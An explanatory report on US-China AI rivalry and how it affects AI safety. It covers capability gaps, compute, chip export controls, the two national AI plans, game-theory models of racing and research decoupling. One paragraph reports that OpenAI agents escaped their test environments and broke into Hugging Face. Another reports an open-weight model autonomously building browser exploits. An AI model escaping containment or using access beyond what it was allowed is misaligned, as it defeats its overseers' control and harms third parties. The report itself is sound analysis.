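# US-China rivalry and AI safety, and the attempts to keep AI from becoming a two-country contest

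## What are the United States and China competing over?

Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States or China. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead, while China has been building up its own chip industry.

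The rivalry affects AI safety because the competing companies and governments also decide how carefully to test AI systems and how long to wait before using them. Some researchers and officials think competition leads these companies and governments to test less carefully and use systems sooner. Others think an American lead allows time for caution. Both views depend on which country is ahead, in what, and by how much.

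### Frontier models and their ingredients

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about medicine or law, and operate a computer for long stretches without help. Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and finish long tasks. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access has a closed model, while an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The leading American models are closed and the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use comparisons of open and closed models to compare China with America.

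Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. This computing power is usually called "compute". Chips are the input to AI that a government can most easily withhold, because very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

The chips need electricity, and China has the advantage in supplying it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a power build-out that could help China narrow the gap. Plentiful power also makes up for some of the inefficiency of Chinese chips. Talent tends to flow to the United States. The writer Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the revenue of American labs attracts engineers from all over the world, including many from China, who come for the salaries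 and the chance to work with much more compute.

Data is harder to count by country, because much of the text, code and images that models learn from is public, and a developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, lets a follower gain some of a leader's ability cheaply. Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights.

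### What safe development requires

Before releasing a new model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon, and for bad behavior, such as deceiving the people who gave it a task. AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI models, also do some of this testing.

Misuse is harder to control with open-weight models than with closed ones. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban abusive customers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a user with some skill can train its safeguards away. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that in a controlled test Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each.

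People also have to keep the AI systems themselves under control. Parrack lists a series of incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and, among other things, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such faults take time to understand and repair. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A developer that fears a rival will be reluctant to take that time voluntarily.

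### How large is the gap?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), gives the most recent measurement of the gap in models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

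Other yardsticks give longer lags:

- On its general index of capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.
- In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March and its GPT-5.5 of April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.
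- *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.
- Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency is six to nine months between the leading labs of the two countries.

The split between public and private tests is probably the most informative evidence here. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the headline figure of three months may understate China's lag. The comparison also leaves out any models American labs have built but not released, as Raschka acknowledges. China probably trails by three to nine months, with the longer figures more likely for difficult and unfamiliar work.

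The gap in compute is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That ratio of roughly seven to one matches Wang's figure, while Parrack puts it at nine to one.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, estimates that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal the performance of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that serves as the common unit. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the site's cooling units in satellite images, used the heat these could remove to estimate the power the computers could draw, and then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the racks. The uncertainty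 is large, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's central estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

China cannot quickly close the gap in computing power by making its own AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of compute would be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei lags because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, which prevents SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its chips, from packing transistors as densely as TSMC.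 Domestic replacements for those machines are unlikely before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and wiring 8,192 of them into one system. It is also limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

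China is only months behind the United States in models despite having a seventh or a ninth of the compute, partly because several American labs share the American total. Parrack estimates that one leading lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research also speeds up less than proportionally with compute, since experiments depend on one another and cannot all run at once. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute yields about 1.9 times the pace. Distillation and published research also help China keep up. The 10% figure counts chips by location, so it excludes the American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

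Model rankings understate the advantage of having more compute. Compute determines how good a country's models are and also how many copies it can run, for its businesses or its armed forces.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls are legal limits on selling a technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American controls on AI, which began in October 2022 with restrictions on advanced chips and the tools for making them. The controls reached beyond American companies and came to involve Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the policy, traces it to the ideas that governments can steer AI by controlling computing power and that the United States should exploit "choke points" in supply chains.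 Later rules changed the chip performance thresholds and added many more Chinese companies to the list of restricted buyers.

Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20, that fell within the limits. Washington banned that too in April 2025, then reversed the ban within months. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration had issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up tiers of countries and a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

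In December 2025 BIS began to license a considerably stronger chip, Nvidia's H200, for China. Records from a House committee list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). People who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

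By then much of the reluctance came from China. Beijing let in the first H200s only in August, approving imports for ByteDance and Tencent case by case. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips.

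An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so 879,000 of them, if they are ever ordered, would provide roughly as much compute as ten Horingers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip has been able to rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet, because US export controls covered physical shipments. The latest tightening, a rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, took effect three days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters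 in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 such chips, less than 1% of Horinger. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

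The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might be passed on. American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on exporting the weights of certain AI models. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Chip restrictions were still unsettled when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

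Whether the controls have worked depends on what they were for. They have kept China short of compute, but they have not kept it from following closely in models. Somala and Bye find that the controls are holding back both the quality and the number of Huawei's chips. The Cairo Review treats DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 as proof that Chinese firms can build advanced AI regardless. It also says the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and led China to retaliate with limits on rare earths. Some defenders of the controls make the separate argument that they allow more time for safety work.

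### Two national plans

In July 2025 the two governments published AI action plans within three days of each other. The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. To help the United States win, the plan proposes to remove regulation that slows developers, build data centres and power plants faster, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications so that they do not turn to China. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. On safety, the plan backs research into how models work and how to control them, and assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

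China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July at a conference in Shanghai. The plan describes AI as a potential "international public good" and does not mention winning. Its 13 points call for shared infrastructure, open-source development, help for poorer countries, common technical standards, risk testing, and a central role for the United Nations.

The plans do differ in tone, but the contrast is somewhat misleading because the American plan is a domestic strategy with a chapter on foreign policy, while the Chinese plan is entirely about foreign policy. A closer Chinese counterpart to the American plan is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Its targets are 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it presents AI as a way to upgrade industry, science and public services.

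American officials have since described their aims much as they did in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, combines the aim of spreading American technology worldwide with that of keeping sensitive technology from those who would threaten US security. (The Trump administration has called all AI "super intelligence", or SI, since September 2026; elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability.) Bessent gave a more defensive reason, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said American labs have to stay ahead because that is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

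### Is it the same race?

Much of the American debate assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence soon after it, will gain an advantage that the other can never overcome. Several analysts doubt that China is racing to build either. The Cairo Review argues that China's most advanced models come from civilian companies that have little or no connection to the military and concentrate on civilian applications. This might be the better strategy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that earlier industrial revolutions rewarded the countries that spread a new general-purpose technology through their economies more than those that pioneered it. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology in this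 way than its research output suggests.

The claim about military links is the weakest part of the case. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies singled out in the House committee's report on the chip licences are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. The listing is an American accusation and proves little by itself, but "little or no links" is too confident. Not all Chinese companies share their government's emphasis, either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that Alibaba was working towards artificial superintelligence.

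A country short of chips would have to put applications first, so China's present focus on them is only weak evidence of what it would do with more compute. The H200 episode is better evidence, because Beijing had a choice. A government convinced that AGI was near, and that the first to reach it would win for good, would probably have taken every chip on offer. Beijing rationed them, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. It still cared about frontier AI, since it let its companies use H200s outside the mainland, but its policy looks more like a plan for a long industrial contest than a sprint to AGI.

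## How could their rivalry make AI less safe?

In February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, spoke at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. She said that AI was improving exponentially while relations between China and the United States were getting worse, so the two countries were losing the ability to work together just when they most needed it.

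According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Fu Ying said that most people think about AI safety on two levels, the harm AI can do in current uses such as finance or health care and the dangers that more advanced systems may bring. She added a third level, geopolitical interference. She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in 2019 that people would find a way to control AI if the United States and China cooperated, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other.

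In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), an article from later that month, Fu accused the United States of "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" by trying to block China's technological progress. The export controls give her some support, since they do aim to hold China back. But she also described a risk that American policy did not create. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she told the panel that Chinese developers move faster than Western ones and that "it's full of problems".

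Her picture of two crossing curves is only a metaphor, because progress in AI and the quality of a relationship can't be measured on the same scale. Judging the claim behind it means asking how a bad relationship between governments would make an AI system more dangerous.

### From rivalry to risk

Rivalry most directly makes AI less safe by leaving less time for testing. A developer that fears a rival is tempted to cut its tests short, and the rival then sees the early release and shortens its own tests.

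*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would therefore leave less time and money for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Officials could come to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

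The atomic bomb is a precedent of sorts, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses it to introduce the subject of risky technologies. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists were still worried when they tested the bomb in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project and prompted this willingness to take risks, which persisted even though Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

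A government could relieve some of the pressure by making all its companies wait. Rivalry gives opponents of such a rule a powerful argument, that it would bind domestic companies but not the rival country's. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post that disputes this reasoning, summarizes it as the belief that if we don't build AGI, someone else will, especially China, and that this would be worse. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited Alibaba's plans as evidence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard objection to a moratorium. The objection can succeed even if China isn't racing, because legislators cannot check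 in advance. They will also hear from any company slowed by a rule, but nobody can show them an accident that the rule prevented.

Rivalry can also cut off scientific exchange. Unlike most strategic technologies, safety research often benefits a country when its rival has it too. If a laboratory in Beijing finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, China is safer when American companies also use the method. When researchers cannot meet or publish together, each country has to discover the same faults for itself. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Chinese and American experts have nevertheless kept up track 2 talks (between scholars, former officials and companies) on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. In Xiao's view, governments find it hard to cooperate on safety when they see every advance in AI as a gain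 for one side and a loss for the other.

Rivalry can also make AI less safe by encouraging secrecy. A government that regards AI as a strategic asset has reason to hide accidents, which keeps others from learning from them. It also has reason to hide its progress, which leaves its rival guessing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and so run more risk than it would if it knew the truth. Such overestimates are likely because military planners have more to fear from underestimating a rival than from overestimating one.

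The obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down, but each country would need a way to verify that the other was keeping it. Otherwise, neither could tell a sincere promise of restraint from a trick. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that in every version of its model, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will. But verification might mean letting outsiders into data centres or showing them unreleased models, which a suspicious government would want to hide.

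Rivalry can also push armed forces to use AI before they understand it. According to an earlier RAND study cited by Stafford and colleagues, the danger will probably be greatest just after AI makes a new military task possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. When the US military switched quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Those crashes mostly hurt the US itself, but an AI system that analyses intelligence could start a war by wrongly predicting an attack and recommending a first strike. Xiao adds that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, so even an accident could provoke retaliation.

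Some of these effects depend on China more than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hurry to beat one another even if China had no AI industry, so the rivalry between the countries only adds to an existing pressure to shorten testing. The rivalry has more influence on government decisions. Washington could order every American developer to wait, but it is less willing to do so because it fears Chinese progress and can't make Chinese developers wait too.

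### A model of the race

Several researchers have used game theory to work out when competitors will give up safety for speed. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The competitors in the model are teams of developers, but a team can equally represent a country.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at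 e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). The leader chooses safety s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its chance of success would be almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. Cutting corners therefore pays when:

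s − D > s(1 − e)

If we cancel s on both sides, we get se > D, or s > D/e. So the leader can stay ahead with safety of at most D/e, or with complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it with a more dangerous system. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Highest safety the leader can afford (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
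| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.6, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.4, for a payoff of nearly 0.4. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the laggard would race. When the leader's safety is 0.4, both choices are worth 0.2, so the laggard gains nothing by cutting corners. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4 to prevent a race, and the laggard never has to carry out its threat.

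Nobody knows what lead in this model would correspond to a few months in reality, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is that halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and it may be easier for governments to do.

Less intuitively, more information about capabilities can increase the danger in this model. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The first case is always at least as safe as the other two. Which of those two is safer depends on enmity (e) and on µ, the range of possible capabilities, which determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if nobody knows anything, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone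 knows everything. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chances are 50%, 78% and 67%, so knowing everyone's capability is safer in that case than each team knowing only its own.

Which teams take risks depends on how much they know. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak. When every team knows the ranking, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have no particular reason to be desperate.

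Complete ignorance was a plausible assumption in 2013, when developers had little idea how hard AI would be to build, but it is much less plausible now that anyone can compare American and Chinese models on public tests. Later work is more favourable to rivals revealing what they still hide. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, they found public information less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

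More competitors generally make the race more dangerous. With e = 1, µ = 2 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

### When safer technology does not lower the risk

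In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Stafford and colleagues model two countries that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Their paper is a working draft, but it gives the clearest account of how advances in safety can backfire.

Each country's knowledge can rise from level 1 to level 3, at which point the country has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Below level 3, a country can deploy the most powerful version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. A disaster takes 1 point from each country, while losing the race takes e points from the loser, where e is less than 1.

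In one of their examples the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. Deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time. The behaviour of the two countries depends on the risk of deploying the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both countries wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both will use the most powerful one if they draw level.
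- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have straight away.

If researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, each use of it is safer, but two countries that would have waited now use it immediately. With the paper's other numbers, this raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, which also happens when drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

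Safety research can still help, because once both countries would deploy the most powerful version of a technology anyway, every further safety improvement lowers the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, because they deploy dangerous technology even when the risk is high. So if relations between the United States and China are as bad as Fu thinks, safety techniques are more likely to help than if the two countries were cautious friends. Stafford and colleagues worry most about small safety advances that lead armed forces to field weapons they had been holding back, such as fully autonomous ones. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing such results until they can reduce the risk substantially.

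Their other main finding is that, if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough, the race is riskier when one country is behind than when the two are tied. A country that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can take some care, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The danger is greatest when a country is close enough to win by taking risks but too far behind to win any other way.

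That conflicts with the D/e rule, under which a longer lead always allows more safety. The results differ because the highest score always wins in the older model, so a leader can give up just enough safety to make a challenge pointless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard has a real chance of winning with inferior technology. China, months behind in AI models and short of chips, looks more like their capable laggard than a country about to give up. But the comparison only works if the Chinese government wants to win a race to AGI, and its rationing of American chips suggests it may not.

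### Is racing rational?

People who think the race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Researchers have used newer models to test whether that description fits.

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

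(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the left-hand side is 2. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8 − c. When c is 1, that comes to 7, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each. When c is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it can expect 3 by accelerating and only 1 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which cooperation is stable once it exists but the countries need enough trust to start.

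The model's conclusion depends largely on the assumption that both countries suffer the loss c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one gets to AGI first. Caution by one country alone therefore makes neither safer, and the best reply to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too. If a careful winner could avoid that loss, holding back would look better.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. In this version, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, provided that careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. As AGI seems to get closer, the prize for being first matters more and restraint becomes harder.

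Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing assume, then a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. The race also raises the risk of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. In their view, states that put their own survival first should prefer mutual restraint, and the obstacle is a lack of trust.

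Roussel and colleagues reach a more conditional answer. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for the case where the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. Both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If they consider it more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

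When one state has a clear lead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it. Critics of a pause have this outcome in mind when they warn about China.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. That evidence is weak for the United States, whose action plan of July 2025 described a race for dominance. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for the ban that the paper defends as feasible. In a separate RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the analysis includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse.

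*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace, and constant racing is no longer stable. At levels in between, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

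In this middle range, a leader cannot end the race just by slowing down first. In one worked example, the rival keeps going at full speed, so a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it races. That small difference is enough to make the leader race.

Hidden progress makes restraint even harder. Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, both companies have agreed to match that pace, and each sees the other's work six months late. A company that cheats by running at full speed can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. In the middle range, if the maximum danger is also low enough, the companies can sustain an agreement only when the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow a company's internal work, which would shorten the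 delay.

This result differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because competitors in the two models can use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot make agreements, so information only affects how desperate they are to win. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other, and information helps them detect cheating. Openness may therefore be dangerous for countries that have no prospect of an agreement, but countries that are trying to keep one need it.

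### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents also compete in elections every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Companies also have their own interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. If the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Some of the recklessness attributed to the contest with China could therefore come from competition inside the United States, and a model with two countries as its only players cannot separate the two causes.

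Many of the models also include a large prize for finishing first. The real prize may be smaller. Abraham and colleagues accept that a country in second place could benefit from the leader's work, as Chinese developers already do through distillation. If the benefits of AI depend mainly on how widely a country uses it, as Jeffrey Ding argues, being first is worth even less. In the RAND equation, a smaller gap between A and B can be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

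In the models, safety is almost entirely a disadvantage. In practice, some of it helps a company compete, since customers prefer AI systems that do what they ask. Speed can also backfire, and Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could turn the public against AI and slow its development. The formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is an extreme case of leaving out such benefits of safety. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Misaligned AI doesn't reduce security in this formula, so the formula can't show a country gaining by being careful.

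Other models fix the pace of safety research in advance. Fudenberg and Koh assume it advances at a constant rate whatever the companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies its model to the United States and China, gives both players the same rate of learning about safety and lists this among its limitations. Such models cannot account for a race drawing researchers away from safety, or for a breakdown in scientific exchange slowing their work. These are two of the main reasons to think the rivalry is dangerous, so the models probably understate the harm.

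The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured the quantities the answers depend on. Leaders act on their own judgements of enmity, the value of being first and the harm a catastrophe would do. In the RAND example, an official who puts the cost of acceleration at 1 should expect any agreement to collapse, while a colleague who puts it at 3 should try to negotiate one.

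## Has the rivalry made AI less safe in practice?

Game theory cannot show how much the rivalry has changed what scientists, legislators and companies do. The effect is easiest to check in scientific exchange, because joint papers provide a public record going back decades. Laws and company decisions leave records too, but the people who make them rarely give all their reasons. An American company may be hurrying because of a competitor in San Francisco, for example, rather than one in Beijing.

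### Joint research

American and Chinese scientists still write many AI papers together. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) presents data up to 2024 in which China is the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the European Union. But joint work makes up a shrinking share of what the two countries publish. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China (2026) that their partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

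ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also finds a peak in 2019, though its 7 million papers cover 74 technologies and not just AI. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the study. To allow for the growth of research in general, ASPI calculates a "collaboration intensity":

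I = C / √(R₁ × R₂)

C is the number of joint papers, with less weight for papers that also have authors from other countries. R₁ and R₂ are the two countries' total research output. If both countries doubled their output while joint papers stayed level, the intensity would halve. By this measure, collaboration between the United States and China is drifting back towards its 2005 level.

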